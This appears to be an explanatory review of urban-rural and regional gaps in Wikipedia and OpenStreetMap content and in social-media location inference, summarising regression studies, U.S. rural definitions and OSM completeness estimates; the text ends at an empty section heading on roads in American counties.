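# Geographic and Urban-Rural Bias in Peer-Produced Content and in Location Inference from Social Media

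## Peer-produced content, location data and the urban-rural scale

Peer-produced content is material that many volunteers write and maintain together. Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap (OSM), a free map of the world, are two of the largest collections, and both contain much information about places. Social media add to this information because some users attach their location to their posts. This material generally covers cities better than the countryside, and some groups of people better than others. Software that learns from it can repeat or increase the imbalance. Much of the research on the problem concerns the United States, so American definitions of "urban" and "rural" are important in what follows.

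### How a place gets into Wikipedia

Wikipedia stores a location for an article's subject when an editor adds a short code with the latitude and longitude. Researchers call such an article geotagged. WikiProject Geographical coordinates, the volunteer group that maintains the conventions, wants coordinates on any article about something that stays more or less in one spot, from a single tree to an ocean, and on events with a single location, such as a train disaster, but not on biographies of living people. A geotagged article may therefore describe a school, a bridge or a shipwreck as well as a town. Johnson, Lin and colleagues counted 218,709 geotagged articles in English about places in the contiguous United States, and 46,124 in Chinese about places in China, for *Not at Home on the Range* (2016), their study of Wikipedia and OSM in the two countries.

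An article must exist before anyone can add coordinates to it. Under Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (geographic features)*, an inhabited place with legal recognition normally qualifies for an article even if very few people live there. A thinly settled county with a dozen small incorporated towns can therefore have a dozen articles to write, but few residents who might write them. Johnson, Lin and colleagues regard this ratio of places to potential local editors as the basic difficulty for peer production in rural areas.

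Automated accounts called bots have written part of the missing content. A bot can take a census table and produce the same paragraph, with different numbers, for thousands of towns. The article on Clayton, Missouri, for example, has a bot-written sentence giving the number of people, households and families in the town as of the 2010 census. Such text is accurate enough, but it gives readers little idea of how one town differs from another.

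### How a place gets into OpenStreetMap

OSM stores an object's shape separately from its description. The basic shape is a node, a single point with coordinates. A way is a series of nodes that form a line, such as a road, or an outline, such as the walls of a building. A relation groups nodes and ways that belong together.

Tags describe the features on the map. Each tag has a key and a value, as in "amenity=restaurant", and a feature can have any number of tags. Mappers agree on common tags by convention and may invent new ones. By May 2026 the map held more than 190 million distinct tags, according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's page *Tags*.

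Without tags, software that uses the map cannot distinguish a hospital from a bar or a highway from a dirt road. A place can therefore be on the map but poorly described. A volunteer on another continent can trace a roof from a satellite image but will probably not know that the building is a clinic or when it opens.

### Who adds the information

Almost anyone can edit either project, and editors' connections to the places they describe vary widely. Some live there, while others are distant volunteers who correct spelling across thousands of articles or map a country they have never visited. Some companies also pay employees to edit OSM.

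Much of the American map came from an import, the bulk loading of existing data. In 2007 and 2008, when the map of the United States was nearly empty, OSM contributors loaded all the roads from TIGER, the US Census Bureau's public-domain file of the country's streets. According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's page *TIGER*, the import got the American map started but also introduced inaccuracies, some of which remain. Contributors have made similar imports in Canada and the Netherlands. A careless import can damage existing data and discourage local mappers, so the wiki's *Import/Guidelines* set rules for the process, and accounts that ignore them may be blocked.

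Local editors are hard to identify. Earlier researchers inferred an editor's country from the IP address behind an edit, but this method is very unreliable at the county scale. Johnson, Lin and colleagues instead say an editor has "local focus" on a county if at least 10% of the editor's edits to geotagged articles concern it. This measures attention rather than residence, so a former resident may qualify, as may a student who edits about both a home county and a college town. To test the measure, two coders read the contributions to 25 randomly chosen articles about very rural places. Rich local information, such as history and culture, made up 61.3% of the text from editors with local focus and 24.0% of the text from all other editors, described in the study as "fly-by" editors. The sample is small, but the large difference gives some reason to treat local focus as a sign of quality.

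### Geotags on social media

The social media equivalent of Wikipedia's coordinates is the geotag, which is a set of coordinates or a place name attached to a post or photo, usually supplied by the user's phone. Twitter, which most of the older studies used, left location sharing off by default, and few users switched it on. In the 2010s only 1–2% of tweets carried a geotag, according to earlier work cited in *The Effect of Population and “Structural” Biases on Social Media-based Algorithms* (Johnson, McMahon and colleagues, 2017).

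Anyone who wanted to map flu symptoms or political opinion from tweets thus had to either discard nearly all of them or estimate where they came from. Many users fill in a location on their profile, but the entries are often jokes or too vague to place. Researchers therefore turned to geolocation inference, which means predicting where a person, post or photo is located when no location is given. Text-based methods use the words of a post, since people mention local teams and towns and use regional expressions. Network-based methods use the known locations of a user's contacts, since people interact mostly with others who live nearby.

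### What people use the data for

Many online maps draw on OSM, and Google was using Wikipedia's geotags on its maps by 2013, according to a Wikipedia editor who spoke to The Signpost (2013), the encyclopedia's community newspaper. Search engines and recommendation systems use both projects to find places near a user and places that resemble one another. Aid workers use OSM after earthquakes and floods, often in regions where no other detailed map exists. Public health researchers estimate the spread of illness from located posts, and some surveillance firms locate tweets for their clients. Developers train AI models on Wikipedia and other public text, so what volunteers wrote about a town may shape what a chatbot says about it. Ordinary readers also look up rural places. Johnson, Lin and colleagues counted about 6,900 page views in one month for articles about places in the median county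 of the most rural class.

### Measuring urban and rural

The studies repeatedly use two American urban-rural measures. In one, the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), a federal agency, sorts every county into one of six levels. This measure starts from metropolitan areas, which the government builds out of whole counties. Each area combines a central county, containing a city of at least 50,000 people, with neighboring counties that have strong commuting ties to it. The current version dates from 2023.

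| Level | Name | Which counties belong | Number of counties | Share of US population (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Large central metro | In a metropolitan area of 1 million or more people, and containing all of its largest city's population, lying wholly inside that city, or having at least 250,000 residents of any principal city | 67 | 30.8% |
| 2 | Large fringe metro | Other counties in metropolitan areas of that size | 368 | 25.5% |
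| 3 | Medium metro | In a metropolitan area of 250,000 to 999,999 people | 395 | 21.2% |
| 4 | Small metro | In a metropolitan area of 50,000 to 249,999 people | 356 | 8.8% |
| 5 | Micropolitan | In an area centered on a town of 10,000 to 49,999 people | 658 | 8.4% |
| 6 | Noncore | All remaining counties | 1,300 | 5.4% |

Manhattan, officially New York County, is at level 1, and Loving County, Texas, the least populous county in the contiguous states, is at level 6. That bottom level contains more than two-fifths of all counties but only about one in twenty Americans. A study that weights every county equally will therefore give a rather different picture of the country from one that weights every person equally.

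The other measure is the share of a county's people who live in areas the Census Bureau defines as urban. The Bureau joins small, densely built blocks of land into settlements, regardless of county lines. In 2010 a settlement needed 2,500 people to count as urban, and everything else was rural. By that definition, 80.7% of Americans lived in urban areas. For 2020 the Bureau raised the threshold to 5,000 people or 2,000 housing units, and the share was 80.0%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Nation’s Urban and Rural Populations Shift Following 2020 Census* (2022) attributes most of the decline to the new rules, which reclassified places with about 4.2 million inhabitants from urban to rural.

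When the main studies of Wikipedia, OSM and Twitter appeared, in 2016 and 2017, about 46 million Americans lived in rural counties (levels 5 and 6). Agri-Pulse, a farm-news outlet, reported nearly the same number, 46.2 million, for July 2024. The census definition gives a much larger rural population, 66.3 million in 2020. Based on figures in the USDA Economic Research Service's *Rural Classifications*, only 29.4 million people were rural under both definitions. More than half of the census-rural population lived in metropolitan counties, and over a third of the people in nonmetropolitan counties lived in towns large enough for the Census Bureau to classify as urban.

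The choice between the census and county definitions of "rural" can reverse a finding. The nonprofit Center on Rural Innovation compared them using data from the same decade. Rural America's population grew 4% between 2010 and 2019 under the census definition, and its poverty rate stayed below the national average. Under the county definition, its population stagnated and its incomes lagged. The difference comes largely from the outskirts of metropolitan areas, which grew by 8% and count as rural only under the census definition.

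Other results are more robust. *Conceptualizing rurality* (James, Brindley and colleagues, 2022) compares death rates from 1968 to 2020 under three county schemes, including the NCHS levels, and reports that a rural disadvantage emerged in the mid-1980s and widened under all three. Because all three schemes draw the same line between metropolitan and nonmetropolitan counties and differ only in how they subdivide each side, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. A comparison with the census definition would have been a harder test.

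Researchers studying online content face the same choice. Johnson, Lin and colleagues used the census share in their regressions and the NCHS levels when they needed distinct groups. In their Twitter experiments, Johnson, McMahon and colleagues merged levels 1 and 2 into "urban", with 55.3% of the population, and levels 5 and 6 into "rural", with 15.0%. They left levels 3 and 4 out of the reported comparison. The Census Bureau classifies a farmhouse in open country at the edge of metropolitan Atlanta as rural, but it counts as urban in those experiments. Such cases probably blur the contrast between the two groups, though leaving out the middle levels sharpens it.

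Comparisons between countries are harder still, because each government defines "urban" differently. China's census, for instance, defines urban areas mainly by administrative district. *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (UN DESA, 2025) reports that 58% of the world's population is urban under national definitions, but 81% lives in cities and towns when a single method is applied everywhere. Many of the settlements that the two approaches classify differently are in sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia.

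### What "bias" can mean

Researchers use "bias" to mean at least four things: a place may have fewer contributors, it may have less content, its content may be worse, or an algorithm may make worse predictions about the place and its people. These are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others. For example, Johnson, Lin and colleagues found that rural America has more Wikipedia articles per resident than urban America, but a smaller proportion of rural articles are good. Counting only articles would therefore suggest that Wikipedia favors rural areas.

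Whether a place has "less content" also depends on the denominator. Content per resident makes places with few residents look better covered, while content per square mile does the same for cities. For maps, a better measure is completeness, the share of real features of a given kind that the map contains. If a district has ten clinics and OSM shows six, completeness for clinics is 60%, however many people live there. The drawback is that measuring completeness requires knowing about all ten clinics.

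Population bias and structural bias are two causes of bad predictions. Population bias is a mismatch between the groups in a dataset and their shares of the real population. A survey about a town's bus service has this bias if it questions only people waiting at bus stops, because it misses residents who drive. Structural bias, a term from Johnson, McMahon and colleagues, is unequal performance that comes from an algorithm's design and remains after the training data are rebalanced. A bathroom scale that shows only whole kilograms works well enough for adults but is nearly useless for newborns, however many are weighed on it. Similarly, adding rural posts can correct a shortage of rural data, but if an algorithm's design suits cities better, it has to be redesigned.

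## Regression studies of Wikipedia and OpenStreetMap content

*Not at Home on the Range*, by Johnson and colleagues, found that rural America has more Wikipedia articles per resident than urban America, but a smaller share of good ones. The researchers compared every county in the contiguous United States and every prefecture in China using regression, a statistical method that estimates how one quantity, such as the share of a county's articles that are good, varies with another, such as the share of its people who live in urban areas.

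### The data

The American half of the study covers 3,109 counties, with an average of about 70 geotagged English articles each. The Chinese half covers 344 prefectures, with an average of about 134 Chinese-language articles each. It uses prefectures, a level of government between the province and the county, because the Chinese government does not release the necessary census figures for anything smaller. The average prefecture has almost four million people, compared with about 100,000 in the average American county, so the Chinese figures blend a good deal of city and countryside.

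The OSM data are snapshots of the whole map, taken in February 2014 for the United States and July 2015 for China. The U.S. snapshot contains 494 million nodes, 32.8 million ways and 263 million tags, while the Chinese snapshot contains 22.6 million nodes, 1.6 million ways and 5.5 million tags.

Johnson and colleagues assigned each article to the county or prefecture that contains its coordinates. They dropped articles about larger areas because otherwise the article on Texas, for example, would count toward whichever county contains the state's geotag. A county's score therefore reflects articles about everything located in it, from schools to creeks, and depends little on the article about the county itself.

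### Why neighboring counties need special treatment

Ordinary regression treats each county as independent evidence, but neighboring counties resemble one another in ways that the listed variables do not capture. Statisticians call this resemblance spatial autocorrelation. If one editor wrote excellent articles about all 99 counties in Iowa, an ordinary regression would count them as 99 independent confirmations that whatever those counties have in common leads to good articles, and the result would look far more certain than it is.

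There are two standard corrections, and Johnson and colleagues chose between them with tests of fit. The spatial lag model adds the neighbors' scores to the equation:

y = ρWy + Xβ + ε

Here y is the quality score, X holds the urban share and any other explanatory variables, β holds their coefficients, and ε is random error. W records which counties are neighbors, so Wy is the average score next door, and ρ is the strength of the resemblance. The spatial error model instead leaves the neighbors' scores out and lets the unexplained part of the score spill across county lines:

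y = Xβ + u, where u = λWu + ε

If ρ or λ is zero, either model reduces to ordinary regression.

Johnson and colleagues also took logarithms of the skewed variables, then expressed every variable in standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.31 therefore means that a county whose urban share is one standard deviation (31.4 percentage points) higher scores 0.31 standard deviations higher on the outcome.

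They ran each regression twice. The first version includes only urban share, so the urban-rural gap it estimates also reflects the fact that rural places are, on average, older, poorer and more Republican. The second controls for those characteristics to estimate how much of the gap remains between otherwise similar counties.

### Five ways to measure quality

Wikipedia's volunteers grade most English articles on a seven-step scale, from "stub" to "featured article". Johnson and colleagues measured the share of each county's articles graded C-class or higher, because Wikipedia's documentation describes C-class as the lowest grade "useful to a casual reader". The grades reflect how much an article covers, so a short article on a hamlet may get a low grade even if it contains everything published about the place.

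The measure for OSM was tag richness, the average number of tags per feature. A restaurant tagged with its name, cuisine and opening hours contributes more to this average than one tagged with only a name.

Another measure, outlink entropy, detects boilerplate. It starts from the links on all the articles about places in a county and asks how widely they spread over other Wikipedia articles:

H = −Σ p log p

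In this formula, p is the share of the county's links that lead to a given article, and the sum runs over all the articles that receive links. Suppose a county has four short town articles with two links each. All four link to the article on the United States Census, two also link to the county and two to the state. The shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and with logarithms to base 2 the entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 2 = 1.5 bits. In another county, four richer articles also contain eight links, but each link leads to a different subject, such as a flood, a railroad or a novelist. Each share is 1/8, and the entropy is 8 × 1/8 × 3 = 3 bits. The first county's links are as varied as if they were spread evenly over about 2.8 subjects, compared with eight for the second.

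This matters because many programs represent an article by the set of articles it links to, so they cannot distinguish two towns with the same census links. However, a county with many articles can score higher on the measure through size alone, because eight links can yield at most 3 bits, while 1,024 can yield 10. Johnson and colleagues describe no adjustment for this.

They also measured how much of the content came from people. On Wikipedia, they traced each word in the final version of an article through its edit history to find who had added it. Counting edits instead would have given a corrected comma the same weight as a new section. They identified bots by their registration or usernames, and searched for the names of two common tools for "batch editing", in which a person uses software to make the same kind of change to many articles. In OSM, they classed a feature as bulk-uploaded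 if its latest edit belonged to a set of more than 1,000 edits made faster than one per second. An imported road therefore counted as human-made once a volunteer corrected its name. This probably overstates the human share in busy areas, where more people are around to make small corrections.

The last measure was the share of text from editors with local focus. To test it, two coders sorted text into four kinds: rich local information, structured data from local sources, administrative edits such as typo fixes, and structured data that a bot might add. Text that a bot might add made up over 39% of what fly-by editors wrote and 16% of what locally focused editors wrote. The two coders overlapped on only five of the 25 articles, where their agreement was fairly good (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

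### The urban advantage in quality

Urban areas did better than rural ones on all five measures. For each standard deviation increase in urban share, the proportion of articles graded C-class or better rose by a relative 47.6%, or 41.2% with the controls. For example, if 10% of the articles in one county reach that grade, the expected proportion in a county 31 percentage points (one standard deviation) more urban is about 15%.

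Differences between the two ends of the NCHS scale are larger. Editors with a local focus wrote 37.6% of the text in core urban counties and 4% in the most rural class. Bots and batch editors wrote 4.5% of the text in the median core urban county and 23.4% in the median county of the most rural class, and they wrote more than 60% in many counties of that class.

The local-focus figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the 10% threshold is easier to reach in a county with many articles. An editor in rural Nebraska who divides their edits evenly among the 20 nearest counties makes only 5% in each, so they do not reach the threshold in any of them. An editor in Los Angeles who focuses just as much on their own surroundings may make all their edits within one county. Even so, the threshold seems unlikely to explain the whole ninefold difference, and the measures that do not depend on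 it point in the same direction.

The table gives Johnson and colleagues' estimated coefficients for urban share. Positive numbers favor urban places. Parentheses mark results not statistically significant at the 5% level, and a dash means the study did not calculate the measure for China.

| Measure | US, urban share alone | US, with controls | China, urban share alone | China, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
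| **Quality** | | | | |
| Wikipedia: outlink entropy | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 | (0.00) |
| Wikipedia: share of articles C-class or better | 0.31 | 0.27 | – | – |
| Wikipedia: share of text from editors with local focus | 0.29 | 0.24 | – | – |
| Wikipedia: share of text written by humans | 0.31 | 0.26 | – | – |
| OSM: tags per feature | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.20 | (0.10) |
| OSM: share of nodes edited by humans | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.22 | (−0.13) |
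| OSM: share of ways edited by humans | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.12 | (0.10) |
| **Quantity per resident** | | | | |
| Wikipedia: articles | −0.51 | −0.42 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| Wikipedia: length of text | −0.47 | −0.41 | −0.14 | (−0.11) |
| OSM: nodes | −0.50 | −0.41 | (0.07) | −0.12 |
| OSM: ways | −0.51 | −0.41 | 0.28 | (−0.04) |
| OSM: tags | −0.54 | −0.43 | 0.17 | (−0.09) |

The controls shrink the quality coefficients only slightly in the US regressions. Rural counties still have worse content than urban counties with the same income, age, voting record, ethnic makeup and share of white-collar jobs.

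### The rural advantage in quantity

By contrast, the lower half of the table shows that rural America has more articles, more total text and more map features per resident than urban America. These coefficients are larger than those for quality. The main reason is that rural areas have more things to describe per resident. Core urban counties average 2,238 residents per Wikipedia article, while the most rural counties average 467.

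These counts are misleading because they give an article that a bot assembled from a census table the same weight as one that a local historian worked on for years. When Johnson and colleagues counted only articles rated C-class or better, the relationship reversed, and the number of articles per resident rose by 24.2% with each standard deviation increase in urban share. Urban counties also had more text per resident from locally focused editors.

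A rough calculation with the averages shows how this can happen. Rural counties have nearly five times as many articles per resident as urban ones, but locally focused editors write only 4% of the text, compared with 37.6% for urban counties. Even if rural articles were as long as urban ones, rural residents would have about half as much locally written text per head. Yet there is more human-written text overall per resident about rural places (a coefficient of −0.42, or −0.37 with controls), so much of it must come from people who pay little sustained attention to the county concerned.

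The American results undermine, as a general rule, the assumption in many earlier studies of bias in peer production that content should be spread equally per head. The number of things worth describing does not keep pace with population, since a county with few people still has creeks, roads, schools and incorporated towns. The assumption is more reasonable for cities of equal size, where it implies that a city of 100,000 in sub-Saharan Africa should have about as many articles, of about the same total length, as a city of 100,000 in California. Two such cities probably have similar numbers of schools and neighborhoods, so if one has a tenth of the articles, its coverage is incomplete.

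Johnson and colleagues propose as a general principle that peer-produced data will be worse in rural areas whenever the ratio of places to potential local editors is much higher there than in cities. They compare this to Linus's law, a saying from open-source software that every bug is easy to find and fix if enough people look at the code. Orrtanna, Pennsylvania, for example, had 173 residents who might have checked its article, while New York City had millions. Where the government keeps the ratio roughly equal, as it does by giving congressional districts similar populations, the rural disadvantage should disappear if rural people edit as much as urban people do.

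The principle works only if local people affect the result. Johnson and colleagues cite Hecht and Gergle's earlier finding that over 25% of edits to English articles about places came from within 100 kilometers. Johnson and colleagues also found signs that rural people participate less, a problem separate from their small numbers. They think that rural participation would have to be "orders of magnitude" higher than urban participation to produce good content about places such as incorporated towns. That holds for Orrtanna compared with New York, but the county averages suggest a smaller difference would be enough. Urban counties have 2,238 residents per article and rural counties have 467, so a rural participation rate about five times the urban one would give each existing article the same number of local editors.

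Since even that is unlikely, Johnson and colleagues argue that rural areas need a different kind of peer production that relies more on automation. For Wikipedia, they suggest Reasonator, a tool that turns entries from Wikidata, its sister database, into sentences. It could add facts that a census table lacks, such as a town's mayor or prominent citizens. For OSM, they suggest software that reads opening hours from business websites, and computer vision applied to satellite images. They also suggest that urban editors might "adopt" a rural region and learn about it. The study tested none of these ideas.

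### China

When urban share is the only explanatory variable, the results for China follow the American pattern. More urban prefectures have more varied links in the Chinese Wikipedia, more tags per OSM feature and a larger share of human-edited map data. The study has no Chinese figures for article grades because nobody had validated the Chinese Wikipedia's grading scale for research.

None of the four quality gaps remains statistically significant once the controls are added. For China, the controls are the shares of people who are male, who are not ethnically Han, who are of working age (15 to 64) and who have been to college. For outlink entropy, the urban coefficient falls from 0.28 to zero, while college education has a coefficient of 0.38. Better-educated prefectures have more varied articles, and being urban seems to make no further difference.

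The OSM results are less clear. Education has no significant association with any of the three map-quality measures, so the results don't show that it explains those gaps. The urban coefficient for tags per feature falls by half, from 0.20 to 0.10, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 344 prefectures. The American data have nine times as many units, making the estimates about three times as precise, so a coefficient of 0.10 there would easily be statistically significant. The Chinese result therefore doesn't rule out an independent urban-rural gap in map quality, but the claim in the study's introduction that the quality difference persists in both countries is well supported only for the raw comparison.

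China also breaks the pattern for quantity, with more ways and tags per resident in cities than in rural areas, the reverse of the American result. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to imports. The TIGER import filled in the rural map in the United States, but Chinese law treats geographic data above a certain accuracy and scale as a state secret, so import tools have no such data to load. They regard OSM in China as an example of what happens without automation, with rural content that is worse and often missing altogether.

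This is plausible, and the import explanation fits what is known about the American map, but the comparison is a weak natural experiment. The American snapshot has 22 times as many nodes as the Chinese one, although China has more than four times as many people. The Chinese map is so sparse everywhere that it must lack volunteers as well as imports. The urban surplus in ways and tags also disappears when controls are added, so differences between the populations of urban and rural prefectures could account for it.

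### Voting, work, income and ethnicity

Among the control variables in the American regressions, politics showed the clearest pattern. With urban share and the other variables held constant, the proportion of articles graded C-class or better was 20.6% higher for each additional standard deviation (14.7 percentage points) in Barack Obama's share of the 2012 vote. That is about half the size of the urban effect. More Democratic counties also had more text from locally focused editors and more human editing in OSM, but their links were slightly less varied, so their content was not better on every measure.

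Counties with more people in management, business, science or the arts, which the study calls white-collar work, did better on all the Wikipedia quality measures. In OpenStreetMap, these counties had more human editing but no more tags per feature.

Income had no association with article grades once the other variables were in the model, though richer counties had somewhat more human editing in OSM and slightly fewer tags per feature. Because white-collar work and income overlap, the income coefficient measures the difference associated with higher income among counties with similar jobs.

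The share of a county's residents who are white and not Latino had no significant association with article grades. Whiter counties had slightly more locally focused text, more human-edited map data, and less varied links. Median age was mostly unrelated to Wikipedia quality, but counties with older populations had more content per resident.

Johnson and colleagues left out some obvious variables. Education was so closely correlated with the other American variables that including it would have made the estimates unstable. Broadband access was nearly universal in the data, which made its distribution too skewed to use. They also tried an indicator for land run by the National Park Service, because they expected tourist areas to differ from farming country, but it barely changed the results, so they removed it.

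### What the regressions cannot show about cause

All of these results are observational and compare different places at one moment. The controls make some alternative explanations less likely, but only those the researchers could measure. Urban counties also have more universities, museums and newspapers, and Wikipedia's editors need published sources. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier work by Sen and colleagues, who found that articles about countries with weaker publishing industries relied less on local sources. If the same is true of counties, part of the "urban" effect may be an effect of having a local press. In that case, recruiting rural editors would help less than expected from the ratio of residents to articles.

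Adding controls can also remove part of the effect being studied. Cities attract white-collar jobs, and if people in those jobs edit more, a regression that holds the jobs constant excludes one of the ways being urban improves content. The raw and controlled coefficients therefore measure different things, and neither is the "true" effect of being rural.

The county results do not describe individuals either. Articles about counties that are more Democratic get higher quality grades, but the editors may be Republicans, students from elsewhere or people who have never visited. Explaining why so few rural people contribute content about their own areas requires evidence about contributors, from surveys and edit histories.

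### Newer measurements

The OSM snapshots are now more than a decade old. English Wikipedia has since grown from 4.6 million articles at the start of 2015 to 6.9 million at the start of 2025, according to the Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia*. The American figures therefore describe an encyclopedia about two-thirds of its recent size.

The closest match to an urban-rural comparison with later data comes from Japan. Matsui, Miyazaki and Murayama (2024), in *Throw Your Hat in the Ring (of Wikipedia)*, examined Wikipedia pages about politicians who had run in local elections over roughly 20 years. Page creation and revision varied with the region's mix of industries and its residents' ages. Most contributors had no registered account, and they were more interested in politicians' pages than registered users were. Matsui and colleagues conclude that voluntary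 contributions may reproduce regional economic disparities. This extends the American finding to another country and to articles about people, which the geotag studies mostly miss. But the study covers one narrow subject and does not repeat the American measures of quality, so it cannot show whether the gap in the United States has narrowed.

Other recent work compares countries or languages. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Wikipedia's Global Geography* mapped more than 7 million geotags in 300 languages, using data from early 2018. It reported an encouraging trend since the previous survey, although the distribution was still highly unequal. The first map, from 2013, covered only the English edition, so some of the apparent change may come from the added languages.

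Africa's share of Wikipedia editors remains very low. In 2025 Anusha Alikhan, the Wikimedia Foundation's chief communications officer, told the science news site SciDev.Net that only 2% of editors were from Africa (*African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*). A copy of the article at The Good Men Project also includes her estimate that the continent accounts for around 10% of articles. If both figures are right, people elsewhere probably write much of Wikipedia's content about Africa, as fly-by editors do for rural America. Both figures should be treated with some caution, because the same statement includes a figure of 15 billion Wikipedia readers, well above the number of people alive.

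Smaller language editions have a similar boilerplate problem. In *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues ran all of non-English Wikipedia through filters that developers normally use to clean web text before training language software on it. The filters removed a large percentage of the material, including repeated templates, placeholder articles, text in the wrong language and a high concentration of bot-written content. Bots can therefore make an edition look large without giving it much to read or learn from. For the same reason, articles per resident overstate how well Wikipedia covers rural counties.

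An analysis of 17,490 articles about events, in four language editions, found that readers' attention was also uneven, skewed toward events in high-income countries, according to Scimex's *Wikipedia pays poor attention to events happening in poorer regions*. This may partly reflect where the readers are. *Preliminary results of Wikipedia readership research* (2026), based on samples of page views from October 2025, reports that readers tend to view content about their own region. The places they read about varied more by region than the broad topics did. If the tendency to read about one's own region also holds within countries, the people who most often come across a thin article about a rural county are those who live nearby.

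## Comparisons of the map with official records and field surveys

Johnson and colleagues compared rural and urban counties by tag richness, which describes only the features already on the map, so an unmapped clinic does not lower the average. To find out what is missing, researchers have to compare OSM with another source, and nobody has a perfect list of the world's roads, buildings or shops.

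### Estimating completeness without a perfect map

Researchers usually divide OSM and a government road file into the same counties or grid squares, then calculate OSM's road length as a percentage of the government's. The result depends on the official file being right. *Using Open Street Map Data in Environmental Exposure Assessment Studies* (2018) reports completeness above 100% in the Bern region of Switzerland and in southern Israel, so OSM either had roads that the official file lacked or classed more roads as major. In the same study, completeness was about 6% lower in Boston than in eastern Massachusetts as a whole, but about 62% higher in Beer-Sheva than in the surrounding region.

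Official lists may also cover different things from the map. *Mapping physical access to healthcare for older adults in sub-Saharan Africa* (2020) used 24,571 health facilities from OSM and an inventory of 98,745 public facilities, compiled mainly from health ministries' lists. OSM had about a quarter as many facilities as the inventory, but its completeness for public facilities could be lower than 25%, because OSM can include private clinics that the inventory leaves out.

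Where no official data exist, a researcher can use satellite and population data to predict how much should be on the map, or look at how the map has grown. In *The world's user-generated road map is more than 80% complete*, Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball (2017) fitted an S-shaped curve to the total length of road mapped in each country over time, and took the level where the curve flattens as the real length. This method can fail when volunteers lose interest, and according to the OpenStreetMap Wiki, a poorly mapped city may look finished because its active mappers have moved away. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball therefore also compared OpenStreetMap with aerial images at 45 points in each country and counted the missing street segments. They concluded that the world's road map was about 83% complete, and that coverage was best in dense cities and sparsely populated areas and worst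 in areas of intermediate density.

*Mapping roadless areas in regions with contrasting human footprint* (2024) reports a conflicting result for the emptiest land. Its comparison with satellite images showed that OSM's roads were least complete where human impact was lowest, and adding the missing roads shrank the roadless areas in its two study regions by 27% and 28%. Differences in sampling probably explain much of the conflict. Barrington-Leigh and Millard-Ball skipped every point with no inhabitants and did not count unpaved tracks, so they would have missed most logging roads.

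Checking names and uses usually requires a visit. Field surveys are slow and can cover only some places, so their main weakness is the choice of places. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, spent three months and drove thousands of miles checking OSM's road data in 30 large North American cities, and found it very good. Because the survey covered only large cities, its result may not apply to farm roads.

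### Buildings in 13,189 cities

The largest estimate for buildings comes from Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues (2023), in *A spatio-temporal analysis investigating completeness and inequalities of global urban building data*. They took their cities from a European Commission database, which defines an urban center as a cluster of one-kilometer squares with at least 1,500 inhabitants each and 50,000 in total. The 13,189 centers hold about 3.5 billion people.

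For roughly half of the centers, Herfort and colleagues had building outlines from governments or from Microsoft, which traces buildings in satellite images by machine. They used these to train a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the total building area in each square from population, night-time lights, land cover, a regional index of human development and the length of road in OSM. The estimate for a city is then a simple ratio:

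completeness = building area in OSM ÷ predicted building area

Building area is a safer measure than building count for this comparison, because a row of terraced houses may be a single shape in one source and ten shapes in another.

As of January 2023, average completeness was 24%. Completeness exceeded 80% in 1,848 centers, which held 16% of the urban population, and was below 20% in 9,163 centers, which held 48%.

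| Region | Urban centers | Average completeness | Share of OSM building data from humanitarian mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and Central Asia | 1,351 | 71% | 1.1% |
| North America | 378 | 64% | 0.2% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 2,421 | 30% | 51.1% |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 1,073 | 20% | 15.2% |
| East Asia and Pacific | 3,068 | 20% | 13.4% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 901 | 12% | 16.9% |
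| South Asia | 3,997 | 9% | 17.8% |
| World | 13,189 | 24% | 10.0% |

The 24% is an unweighted average over centers, so a town of 50,000 counts as much as a megacity. Completeness is higher in larger cities, at 41% in those with more than 1.5 million inhabitants and 23% in those with fewer than 200,000. China's many cities, which OSM hardly covers, also lower the average.

Where Herfort and colleagues could check the model's estimates of completeness, they were off by about six percentage points on average, and by nine in sub-Saharan Africa. There were no reference buildings for China. Some of the likely errors make OSM look more complete than it is. Microsoft's outlines miss some buildings, so the model learns to predict too few. Missing roads probably have the same effect, since the model uses OSM roads to predict buildings. Still, errors of this size cannot explain the gap between 9% completeness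 in South Asia and 71% in Europe.

Wealth explains only part of the pattern. Completeness averages 59% in regions of very high human development, 15% to 17% in the middle groups, and 28% in the least developed regions. Herfort and colleagues attribute the higher figure in the least developed regions to humanitarian mapping, in which volunteers worldwide trace buildings and roads from satellite images for aid organizations. The practice grew out of the response to the 2010 earthquake in Haiti.

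*The evolution of humanitarian mapping within the OpenStreetMap community* (Herfort, Lautenbach and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study by the same team, found that humanitarian mapping had contributed 60.5 million of the 426.4 million buildings ever added to OSM by May 2020, but only 4.5 million of the 175.7 million roads. Humanitarian mapping follows disasters and funded projects. Nepal, which had a major earthquake in 2015, and Swaziland, where a malaria program needed maps, received far more of it than expected from their population and level of development. Pakistan, Somalia, Rwanda and Niger received less than expected. Regions of low and medium development had 46% of the world's people but still only 28% of the mapped buildings and 16% of the mapped roads.

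Coverage also varies within cities. In Las Vegas, a few neighborhoods are almost complete while large areas are blank, and in Abidjan, Ivory Coast, whole neighborhoods are missing next to fully mapped ones. In such cities, average coverage is a poor guide to coverage on any one street.

These results describe inequality between and within cities. The data exclude villages and small towns, such as a market town of 10,000 people, so the 24% does not measure the gap between town and country. Herfort and colleagues warn against applying their results to rural areas. They note that OSM tends to be better in cities, but that a village covered by a humanitarian campaign may be better mapped than the places around it.

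*Analysis of OSM building data completeness using new data*, on Heidelberg University's GIScience blog, repeats the analysis with data up to May 2024. Average completeness had risen by 2.8% since January 2023, more slowly than in earlier years. The rise was between 5% and 6.1% in North America, the Middle East and North Africa, and sub-Saharan Africa, and Lagos gained more than any other large city. The new analysis uses updated inputs and more urban centers, so adding its increase to the published 24% would not give a precise current figure. At a similar pace, most of the cities that were nearly blank in 2023 will remain so for years.

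### Roads in American counties

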